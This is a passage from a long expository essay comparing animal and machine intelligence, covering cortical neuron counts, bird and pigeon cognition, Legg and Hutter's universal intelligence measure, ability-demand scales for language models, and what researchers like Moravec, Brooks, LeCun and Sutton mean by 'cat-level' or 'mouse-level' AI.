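| Raccoon | 34 | 0.8 | 2.1 billion | 438 million |
| Cat | 35 | 1.1 | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Dog | 86 | 1.0 | 2.3 billion | 528 million |
| Lion | 199 | 0.5 | 4.7 billion | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 315 | 0.5 | 9.6 billion | 251 million |
| Human | 1,500 | 7 to 8 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

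Ranking species by total neurons puts elephants far above humans. But 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has about 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons may help it control its trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex has a third as many neurons as a human's. The researchers conclude that the number of cortical neurons may explain humans' superior abilities.

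That conclusion relies on a different measure from the one Herculano-Houzel had proposed earlier, which was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By the earlier measure, elephants have three times as many neurons as humans. The trunk may well justify leaving out the elephant's extra neurons. However, the researchers note that the cerebellum also works with the parts of the cortex involved in thought, so leaving it out entirely needs a better reason than that humans would otherwise rank below elephants.

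Ranking species by cortical neurons alone also gives surprising results. The bear's cortex weighs nine times as much as the cat's but has about the same number of neurons. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues suspect that large carnivorans can't get enough energy to support both a huge body and a cortex with many neurons. But they studied only one bear, and its cortex was unusually thin for its area, possibly because the tissue had wasted away. The raccoon's brain weighs about the same as the cat's but has 75 percent more cortical neurons.

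AI researchers often use mice, cats and dogs as milestones, and one of them, Yann LeCun, has compared the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in animal brains with the number of parameters in AI models. Neuron counts don't give the number of synapses, but they suggest how hard it would be to place these three animals on one scale. The mouse ranks last on all four measures. The dog ranks above the cat on every measure except EQ, where the cat is slightly higher.

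Even that result depends on which dog is measured. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues examined a 7.45-kilogram mixed-breed dog and a 32-kilogram golden retriever. By Jerison's formula, the small dog has an EQ of 1.28 and the retriever 0.95, with the cat in between. Yet the retriever has 46 percent more cortical neurons than the small dog. EQ is poorly suited to comparing individuals of one species, but with so few animals, individual differences can easily change how the species rank. The team had only one cat, so its counts are weak evidence about cats and dogs in general, and they don't measure how well either animal solves problems.

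Whales could overturn the cortical ranking. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has more neurons than humans do in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. They used stereology, which involves counting cells in a sample of thin slices and scaling up the result. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* gives their figure as over 37 billion and disputes it, because counts from related land mammals imply that the pilot whale's cortex should have only about 3 billion.

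The two numbers differ twelvefold, so they would put the whale either far above humans or below the elephant. The lower number is a prediction from other species rather than a count, and whales might be an exception. The two methods have given similar results for other brains, so the choice of method alone does not explain such a large gap. Estimates for humans also vary, though much less. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons.

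### Small brains with many neurons

In April 2016, Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron counts might explain how crows matched apes, but said that someone would first have to count the neurons in birds' brains. Two months later, *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reported such counts. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. Corvids and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex.

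Birds and mammals evolved higher neuron counts separately. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* compares 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles, and finds that birds and mammals evolved larger brains with more densely packed neurons. Total neuron count is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two groups. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that songbirds have about as many neurons in the pallium as in the cerebellum, while mammals have about a quarter as many in the cortex as in the cerebellum.

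A raven's neurons are densely packed, which helps explain why it is more capable than its 14.5-cc brain might suggest. But it still has only about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, while a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion in its cortex. If the two are equally capable, something besides neuron count must matter.

The best evidence that neuron counts predict behaviour comes from comparing bird species. The University of Barcelona's *Quantification of neuron numbers in over a hundred avian species* (2022) describes how Daniel Sol and colleagues combined neuron counts for 111 species with more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds trying new foods or new ways of feeding. The reports include sparrows blocking supermarket door sensors to steal food and jackdaws cracking nuts by throwing them onto pavements.

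A common bird that lives near people will appear in more reports than a rare one, so the researchers adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species, how large its range was and whether it lived in towns. They also allowed for shared ancestry. Species with more neurons in the pallium still innovated more. The number of neurons in the cerebellum was a weaker predictor, and the number in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, was weaker still.

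Sol and colleagues think their results may settle the dispute between absolute and relative brain size. As birds evolve more pallial neurons, their brains become larger both in absolute terms and relative to their bodies, so either measure can roughly substitute for the neuron count. Absolute size alone is misleading for an ostrich, whose brain is large mainly because its body is large. This is a good explanation for birds, but inventing ways to feed is only one kind of intelligence, and the study did not rank birds against mammals.

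### What pigeons can do with few neurons

A raven has 17 times as many neurons in its pallium as a pigeon. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) asked whether pigeons do correspondingly worse on tests. It reviewed five abilities tested with similar procedures in pigeons or their close relatives and in other animals, and found that pigeons matched primates on three.

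- **Short-term memory.** Animals saw several coloured squares and had to notice which one had changed. After long training, pigeons remembered slightly more squares than macaques did, and carrion crows did as well as monkeys in a similar test.
- **Number.** Monkeys that had learned to put pictures of one to four items in order could also do it with larger numbers, such as seven and nine. Pigeons learned the task more slowly but did equally well with the new numbers.
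- **Written words.** Monkeys and pigeons learned to tell four-letter English words from meaningless strings of letters, and could then classify words they had never seen.

Pigeons and their relatives fell short on the other two. Ring doves could find a hidden object but, unlike great apes and corvids, could not follow it through a series of hidden moves. In mirror tests, two of five magpies scratched off a coloured sticker that they could see only in the mirror, and some chimpanzees and orangutans have passed similar tests. Pigeons learned to peck at such marks for food, but no one reported that they then used mirrors for anything else.

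Güntürkün and colleagues concluded that neuron counts are better at predicting how quickly an animal learns, and how easily it applies a rule to something new, than at predicting what it can eventually do. On the three tests where pigeons matched primates, the primates were monkeys, not the apes suggested by the review's title. According to the review, chimpanzees can distinguish quantities much closer together than pigeons can. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion well for pigeons and monkeys, but less well for pigeons and apes.

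Where pigeons rank depends on whether researchers compare animals' best scores or the training needed to reach them. The best scores on these three tests fit Macphail's view that nonhuman vertebrates are equally intelligent. The amount of training fits a ranking by neuron count, unless contextual variables explain why pigeons learn more slowly.

### Brains also run bodies

Barton and Barrett think the debate over the right measure is misguided, because brains grow for many different reasons. Much of the variation in brain size reflects the ways that animals sense the world and move through it. Owls are an example from Sol's birds. They have a large forebrain partly because they have an enlarged area for vision, so a count of their pallial neurons would exaggerate their capacity for anything else. (The main analysis left owls out, because people rarely see nocturnal birds innovate.)

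One remedy is to count only the neurons that aren't devoted to sensing or moving. Ströckens and colleagues (2022) take this approach with corvids in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance*, focusing on associative areas, which combine information from different sources. Barton and Barrett doubt that anyone can separate these neurons from the sensory and motor ones. In primates, signals from the eyes spread through much of the cortex. A macaque's first visual area is about half the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14 percent of the human size. Those later areas also help with attention, working memory and number, so it is unclear whether their larger size in humans should count as better vision or better thinking.

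They compare the debate to an argument over whether engine size or the number of cylinders is the better measure of an engine. Either may be related to acceleration, but neither explains how an engine works, and comparing a car's engine with an aeroplane's makes the problem worse. They add that intelligence is a harder case, because acceleration is at least a real property that people can measure directly.

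Their example also suggests a reply, since a car buyer can learn something useful from an engine's size without knowing how the engine works. Similarly, the number of neurons in a bird's pallium can help predict how often its species will innovate, even if many of those neurons serve vision or movement. Sol's results show that this works reasonably well among birds, and Deaner's suggest that brain size is similarly predictive among primates.

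This reply supports using neuron counts to predict some kinds of performance within a group of related animals, but it gives no way to convert counts between groups. A raven has nearly five times as many neurons in its pallium as a cat has in its cortex, and about a sixth as many as a chimpanzee. To rank the three species by these ratios, researchers would need to know that a neuron contributes as much to solving problems in a bird as in a mammal. The raven's perfect score on the cylinder task is some reason to doubt that.

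## Could one number measure any animal or machine?

Neuron counts don't provide a common scale for comparing the intelligence of ravens and cats, let alone cats and computer programs. A measure based only on what an animal or machine achieves would avoid this problem. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed such a measure. They wanted a single scale for every agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, "from a fly to a machine learning algorithm."

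Legg and Hutter compared many published definitions of intelligence to find what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The *NSF Workshop Report*, which came out of a 2023 meeting on animals from flies to macaques, uses this definition "for the sake of coherence" without endorsing it over others. The report does not use the formula that Legg and Hutter built on the definition.

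### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to find out what earns rewards, as an animal does in training. The rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

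Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate, and the terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and μ is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

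A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but almost certainly no short program can print a trillion random digits. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's definition assumes a particular "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

Simple environments count for more partly because there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Weighting simple environments more heavily gives higher scores to agents that try simple explanations first. A complex environment can be easy, since it might give the full reward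 whatever the agent does.

### Two agents and two levers

Suppose only two environments exist, each with a left and a right lever. In the first, the left lever always gives a reward. In the second, a lever gives a reward only if the agent pressed the opposite lever last time. One agent, the repeater, tends to stick with whichever lever has rewarded it before, and the other, the alternator, always switches. Their expected rewards below are invented. In the totals, the first environment is simpler, with a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of 1/8, and the second has a complexity of 5 bits and so a weight of 1/32.

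| | Reward when left pays | Reward when switching pays | Υ if "left pays" is simpler | Υ if "switching pays" is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.091 |
| Alternator | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

The repeater's first total, for example, is 0.9/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.128. The repeater is more intelligent if "left pays" has the shorter program, and the alternator is more intelligent if "switching pays" does. If the programs are the same length, the alternator wins by 1.5 to 1.4 before weighting, but it loses if the "left pays" program is one bit shorter.

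Legg and Hutter applied the full formula to some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. An agent that only records which actions have earned rewards scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that it can use. They argue that this agent would also score higher than Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, because Deep Blue could only play chess. If the rules of chess took just 100 bits to describe, the game's weight in the total score would be less than one in a million trillion trillion.

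The measure doesn't guarantee that humans come first, which is an advantage over Romanes's chart and the encephalization quotient. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. But the weights discount much of what comparative psychologists study. Remembering thousands of hidden seeds, or the ranks of 200 other ravens, helps in environments that take many bits to describe, and each of these environments would add almost nothing to a bird's score.

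### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but a theorem about complexity partly reassured them. Any reference machine can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. That change hardly matters for something that takes a million bits to describe, but it matters much more for the short programs that have most of the total weight, because a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

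Hutter later helped show how bad the problem can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment where an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it earns the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it earns nothing. Someone can choose weights that give this environment 99.9 percent of the total. An agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities.

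Even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scorer uses a suitably contrived reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the maximum score when the scorer uses the same reference machine as it does, but another contrived machine puts its score near zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can justify one machine over the others.

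The natural reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they found that it had little effect on their ranking of simple agents too. This is plausible when comparing an agent that can learn with one that acts at random, but it is less reassuring when comparing two animals that are each better at different things.

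It is also hard to say which machines are natural. One could accept only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by considering how easily all the machines simulate one another. He hoped this would yield a stable set of probabilities for the machines, but Leike and Hutter report that no such set exists.

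Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other if the list of environments includes everything a computer can simulate. For any agent, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish a rival for doing something else. Legg and Hutter included every computable environment to avoid favouring any species or culture, but this means dominance cannot rank any agents and every comparison depends on the weights.

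### Are simple environments more important?

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe. It doesn't imply that success in a simple world matters more than success in a complicated one, especially for an animal that lives in a complicated one.

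*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies an earlier assumption, that success in one environment can be compared with and added to success in any other. The formula makes this possible by measuring all success as reward. With animals, this brings back Bitterman's problem of making a reward equally attractive to different species.

### From a definition to a test

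Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter therefore call Υ a definition rather than a test. They suggest estimating it by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

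José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had already built a narrower test on similar principles. His C-Test asks people to complete sequences of letters and grades each sequence by its complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a complexity of 12. Its measure of complexity also counts a program's running time, so the complexity can be calculated. Legg and Hutter report that people's results looked reasonable, but they object that the test asks people only to spot patterns, not to act. The test also can't be used on animals such as mice.

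### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo later developed methods for evaluating animals and machines together, most fully in his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) explains that he distinguishes between evaluating performance on a task and evaluating an ability. Winning at chess is performance on a task, while an ability is more general and should also help predict performance on other tasks.

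In 2021 he and four colleagues split general intelligence into two quantities, capability and generality. Capability is how much difficulty an agent can handle overall, and generality is how consistently it succeeds on tasks up to its limit. For example, if tasks come in ten levels of difficulty, one agent might solve every task up to level 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. If capability is the sum of the success rates at each level, the first agent scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. They have the same capability, but the first is far more general. You can predict whether the first agent will solve a task from the task's difficulty, whereas the second has a 50% chance at every level.

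A single average would give these two agents the same score. Reporting their generality as well distinguishes them, but it still requires one scale of difficulty for all the tasks. To compare a bloodhound with a person, for example, someone has to decide how difficult it is to find food by smell.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Hernández-Orallo also helped develop a newer approach that avoids a single scale of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each test question on 18 scales. Most of the scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, or areas of knowledge. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A question about where Sally will look for her marble, when she doesn't know that Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds but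 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 existing sets of tests, after checking that its ratings closely matched ratings five people had agreed on. They gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. One version of Meta's Llama had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

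Zhou and colleagues call these scales absolute because a model's ability shouldn't depend on which other models took the test or on how many hard questions the test contained. Llama answered 62 percent of the science questions correctly. If the researchers had repeated the hardest ones hundreds of times, that figure would have fallen below 40 percent, but Llama's estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3.

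The scales can also explain failures. Suppose that a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and that a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and extra strength in the third won't help. Averages would hide this shortfall, since the model's average ability of 2.25 is well above the question's average requirement of 1.25.

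To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. When a model had answered one question correctly and another incorrectly, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 percent of the time. The figure was 81 percent for types of task that the researchers left out when building the predictor, and 75 percent when they left out whole sets of tests. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give 50 percent, because every question would have the same predicted chance of success.

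Average scores are a weak baseline, since a single ability score combined with a single difficulty rating for each question would do better. The researchers, who call themselves the ADeLe Team, argue in a later note that one dimension still explains and predicts too little. They also criticise using factor analysis to find the abilities of AI systems. Studies of language models have found one, two or three factors, depending on the models and tests. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because that ability creates no differences between them. However, eighteen scales may be more than necessary, since Zhou and colleagues could predict almost as well with six.

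No animal has a score on these scales. The questions are all text, and the scales only partly cover navigation and leave out robotics. The ADeLe Team suggest that a moderate number of basic abilities might apply to humans, animals and machines, but the experiment tested only language models. The rubrics also draw heavily on human psychology, so extending them to animals would be open to Barton and Barrett's objection. To test animals, researchers would need scales for abilities such as tracking a scent, and tasks that don't depend on reading.

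### What one number can tell us

A single number works well when a practical purpose determines the weights. An engineer can use an average to choose between two learning algorithms if the test environments resemble the ones where the chosen algorithm will run. A single number is also safe when one agent does at least as well as another on every relevant task. Nobody can calculate Υ, but researchers can use it to prove things about ideal agents and about the limits of the measure itself.

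A total can't show which abilities produced it. Suppose a third agent has an expected reward of 0.775 in the "left pays" environment and 1.0 in "switching pays". If "left pays" is the simpler environment, the agent's total is 0.775/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.128, the same as the repeater's, even though it earns twice as much as the repeater in "switching pays". A machine could likewise match a mouse's total without being able to do what a mouse does.

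## What do researchers mean by mouse-level or cat-level AI?

AI researchers have used animals as milestones for decades, but they rarely say which of an animal's abilities a machine would have to match. The best-known statements come from four researchers, who don't all mean the same thing by an animal's level.

### Moravec's robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that general-purpose robots would develop in four generations, with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He measured their computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

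| Generation | Computing power | Expected | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | By 2010 | Doing simple chores exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | No date given | Learning from success and failure |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | No date given | Rehearsing tasks in a mental simulation |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | By 2040 | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec based the figures on the human retina, whose circuits detect edges and movement. They make about ten detections a second in each of about a million small regions of the image. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. A human brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as these circuits, so matching it should take about 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

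Brain weight is the only fact about an animal that this calculation uses, so an elephant would score three times as high as a human. The animal labels are also imprecise. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which uses the same method, puts a gram of rat brain at 50,000 MIPS. At that rate, matching a mouse's brain, which weighs about 0.4 grams, would take only 20,000 MIPS, a fifth of what Moravec gave his mouse-like robots.

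Moravec's forecast covered more than hardware. He wrote that his path "roughly recapitulates the evolution of human intelligence", only ten million times faster. A year earlier, in an exchange with Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he had complained that the founders of AI tried to copy only "the conscious surface of human thought". He proposed developing robots in stages that parallel the evolution of the brain, "to create the necessary foundation". His proposal uses the phylogenetic scale as an engineering plan, in which each generation of robots supplies what the next one needs.

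Moravec also said he would be proved wrong about hardware if computers became powerful enough to match a whole brain and robots still lacked some animal or human skills. That would mean brains have an ability that computers lack. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he had predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. That was roughly right, if we count each operation of a graphics chip as an instruction, and robots still lack many animal skills. But he set no limit on how long programmers might need to write the software, so his assumption about hardware could still be true.

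### Brooks's mouse and dog

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. Three of them concern minds:

- An AI system "at the level of a mouse", with an ongoing existence in which no day repeats another, will arrive no earlier than 2030.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will arrive no earlier than 2048.
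- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or with a six-year-old's understanding of humans, will not arrive before 2050.

All three were still on the list in mid-2026, when Brooks reviewed the remaining predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). The dates are lower limits, so he isn't predicting a mouse-level machine in 2030. He wrote in 2018 that many people thought robots had already matched dogs, but that "we are not at all there". He left that comment unchanged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

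Each of the three predictions is about a different quality, although together they look like rungs on a ladder. The mouse seems to represent continuity. Brooks said in 2018 that he would need a whole post to explain the mouse prediction, but his comments on a related one give a clue. He thinks language models would need some form of memory for events, and probably continuous updating, to become coherent companions in conversation. He wants an agent that knows what should be the same as yesterday and what is likely to have changed. A mouse presumably knows this about its surroundings, but so do many other animals, and the prediction would mean much the same if he had chosen a chicken. The dog prediction is about how a robot seems to people, including how faithful it seems, and faithfulness isn't usually considered a form of intelligence.

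It would also be hard to tell when a machine had reached either level. Brooks has added a "hemming and hawing" category for achievements that look like what he predicted but work differently, such as driverless taxis that ask human staff for help. Since he hasn't named a test for the mouse-level system, its arrival could easily end up in that category.

### LeCun's dogs, cats and rats

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He led AI research at Meta for years and now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models. He therefore stands to gain commercially if those models fall short, though he was comparing them unfavourably with animals well before he founded the company.

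In 2023, Yann LeCun observed that AI could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to load a dishwasher, according to TheWrap's *Dogs Are Smarter Than Current Artificial Intelligence, Meta AI Chief Says*. He concluded that researchers were missing something big they would need to reach "even dog intelligence". But dogs can't load dishwashers either, so his example shows a gap between machines and people.

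By 2024 he had switched his comparison to cats. Slashdot quotes an October 2024 article in which he credits them with lasting memory, an internal model of their physical surroundings, and some ability to reason and plan. In February 2025 he said that researchers couldn't reproduce "cat intelligence or rat intelligence", according to Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in July 2026 he was still saying no machine could do what a ten-year-old can, or even what a house cat can.

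LeCun has switched animals several times, but the abilities he says AI lacks have hardly changed. Dogs, cats and rats presumably all have these abilities to some extent, so his claim would be the same whichever of the three he named.

He also rejects the term "artificial general intelligence", because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*), which he defines as the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans, not necessarily at the human level (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). That specialisation is hard to reconcile with a single ladder, because if humans and cats each have the abilities their own ancestors needed, there is no reason to expect humans to have every ability cats have.

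### Comparing synapses with parameters

LeCun made his most precise comparison in February 2024, in remarks quoted by Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). He said that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons, each with about 2,000 synapses. That makes about 1.6 trillion synapses, which he treated as equivalent to a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 reportedly combined eight models with 220 billion each, or 1.76 trillion in total.

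LeCun said, "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," and asked why the models weren't as smart as one. He concluded that researchers were missing something "conceptually big". He used the arithmetic to argue that a machine can match a cat in size without matching it in ability.

The match in size is rough. The one cat whose neurons Jardim-Messeder and colleagues counted had 1.2 billion in its whole brain, including 250 million in its cortex. At 2,000 synapses per neuron, that makes 2.4 trillion synapses in the whole brain and 0.5 trillion in the cortex. GPT-4 therefore had three-quarters as many parameters as the cat's brain had synapses, or three and a half times as many as its cortex had. By the same method, GPT-3.5 was already slightly larger than a mouse brain.

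A more serious problem is that synapses and parameters aren't equivalent. Language Log points out that a synapse, together with the cells it connects, is a much more complicated system. If that complexity matters, GPT-4 could in effect have been far smaller than a cat's brain, and lack of size might still explain its shortcomings. But much of a cat's brain controls its body and processes its senses, so the part a language model would need to match may be smaller than the whole. Nobody knows how large either correction should be, so the comparison can't show whether machines lack a concept or just capacity.

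### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to invent reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language "a small veneer on the surface".

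Sutton thinks intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that animals develop it by acting and seeing what happens. Unlike language models in training, he said, animals never receive examples of the correct action. He argued that language models learn what people would say and don't change when something unexpected happens.

Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so researchers should study what makes humans special. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic. Henrich says people have to copy their elders, who have inherited many small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but considered copying a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

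Evidence from comparative psychology casts doubt on the idea that the addition is small. In the Primate Cognition Test Battery, young children were far better than chimpanzees at copying a demonstrated solution. Even Lind and Jon-And, who share Sutton's emphasis on simple learning, see a large gap between humans and other animals in memory for sequences. And even if humans have only one or two mechanisms that squirrels lack, those mechanisms could account for most of what people want AI to do.

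Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build his alternative, agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### Four meanings of "cat-level"

These statements use animals in four different ways.

| Meaning | A machine is cat-level if | Must animals form a ladder? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal hardware | Its computing power or size matches a cat's brain | No |
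| Equal performance | It does at least as well as a cat on an agreed list of tasks | No |
| Same way of learning | It learns from experience as a cat does | No |
| Necessary stage | It has what any machine must have before it can reach human level | Yes |

A machine can be cat-level in one sense and not in another. GPT-4 had roughly cat-level hardware by LeCun's arithmetic, but it did not perform at a cat's level. A robot might also match a cat on every task on a list without learning anything the way a cat does, because engineers had programmed each skill separately.

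Equal performance is the clearest of the four meanings, if someone lists the tasks. The machine then has to score at least as high as the cat on every task. Each animal would need its own test, because matching a cat doesn't place the machine above animals that people usually rank below cats. For example, cleaner wrasse outperformed apes at choosing the food that would soon disappear, so a machine that matched an ape on every task the ape can do might still score lower than the fish.

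The way of learning Sutton has in mind isn't specific to any one animal. Patel remarked in the interview that all mammals seem to keep learning throughout life, while AI systems don't. If so, squirrels, mice and cats are equally good examples, and "squirrel-level" doesn't describe a level. The game programmer John Carmack, who now works on AI, similarly stresses learning from a stream of interactive experience "as humans and animals do" in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025). He grants that training on huge amounts of text could still be enormously valuable.

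LeCun's plan also relies on learning from experience, though mainly by watching. The Next Web reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision. Brodsky reports LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours for such a child, which implies about 1.7 million bytes a second. Vision therefore provides a lot of data, but using it doesn't make a machine learn like an animal. V-JEPA 2, a system built on LeCun's ideas, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

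Of the four meanings, only "a necessary stage" implies that the milestones must be reached in order. If cat-level AI has to come before human-level AI, the fact that we don't have it yet is evidence about how far away human-level AI is.

### The argument for longer timelines

LeCun often uses the cat to argue that human-level AI is not close. In April 2026 he said that "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He hasn't set out the argument step by step, but one version would run as follows.

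1. No AI system has cat-level intelligence.
2. Human-level intelligence contains cat-level intelligence. (This premise needs the ladder.)
3. Therefore, nobody can build human-level AI before cat-level AI.
4. Cat-level AI requires discoveries that will probably take many years.
5. Therefore, human-level AI is probably many years away.

Premise 2, the nesting claim, is false if taken literally, because cats can hear pitches too high for people and hunt in light too dim for people to see well. A defender can exclude these as sensory abilities. The premise then covers only abilities that humans also have, so it is true only because of how the abilities were selected, and "cat-level" means whatever abilities cats and humans share.

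Even if intelligence does lie on a single ladder, that doesn't tell us how long machines will take to climb it. Moravec believed in such a ladder and expected machines to go from lizard level to human level in 30 years. Sutton's remark suggests that most of the distance lies below the squirrel. If so, human-level AI could follow soon after the first squirrel-level machine. Anyone who expects a long wait therefore needs separate evidence for premise 4.

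LeCun has such evidence, but it is mostly historical. He told the audience at Brown that in 70 years of AI, progress had always been harder than researchers expected. The slow progress of robots supports him. Moravec expected lizard-like robots to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010. Robots now vacuum many homes, but Brooks, who cofounded a company that has sold many of them, reported in 2026 that nobody had plausibly demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. This shows that some physical skills are hard for machines, but not that machines must master those skills before they can acquire other human abilities.

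LeCun has also used the comparison with cats to argue about AI safety. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI warned that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. Slashdot quotes LeCun's reply that people first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat.

The reply is persuasive because, if humans are smarter than cats and "smarter" always means the same thing, anything smarter than a human must also be smarter than a cat. But if "smarter" means having a higher average across many abilities, a machine that plans its movements worse than a cat could still be smarter than a person. If it means dominance, that machine isn't smarter than a person, but it could be far better at breaking into computers, and people might struggle to control it for that reason alone. Whether a system needs controlling depends on which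 abilities it has, and a comparison with cats leaves out most of the relevant ones.

### Keeping the argument without the ladder

LeCun's conclusion doesn't have to depend on ranking cats below humans. A more modest argument uses only particular abilities.

1. Cats and humans can both remember from day to day, predict how their actions will affect objects, and plan in unfamiliar places.
2. AI systems lack at least some of these abilities.
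3. Human-level AI needs them.
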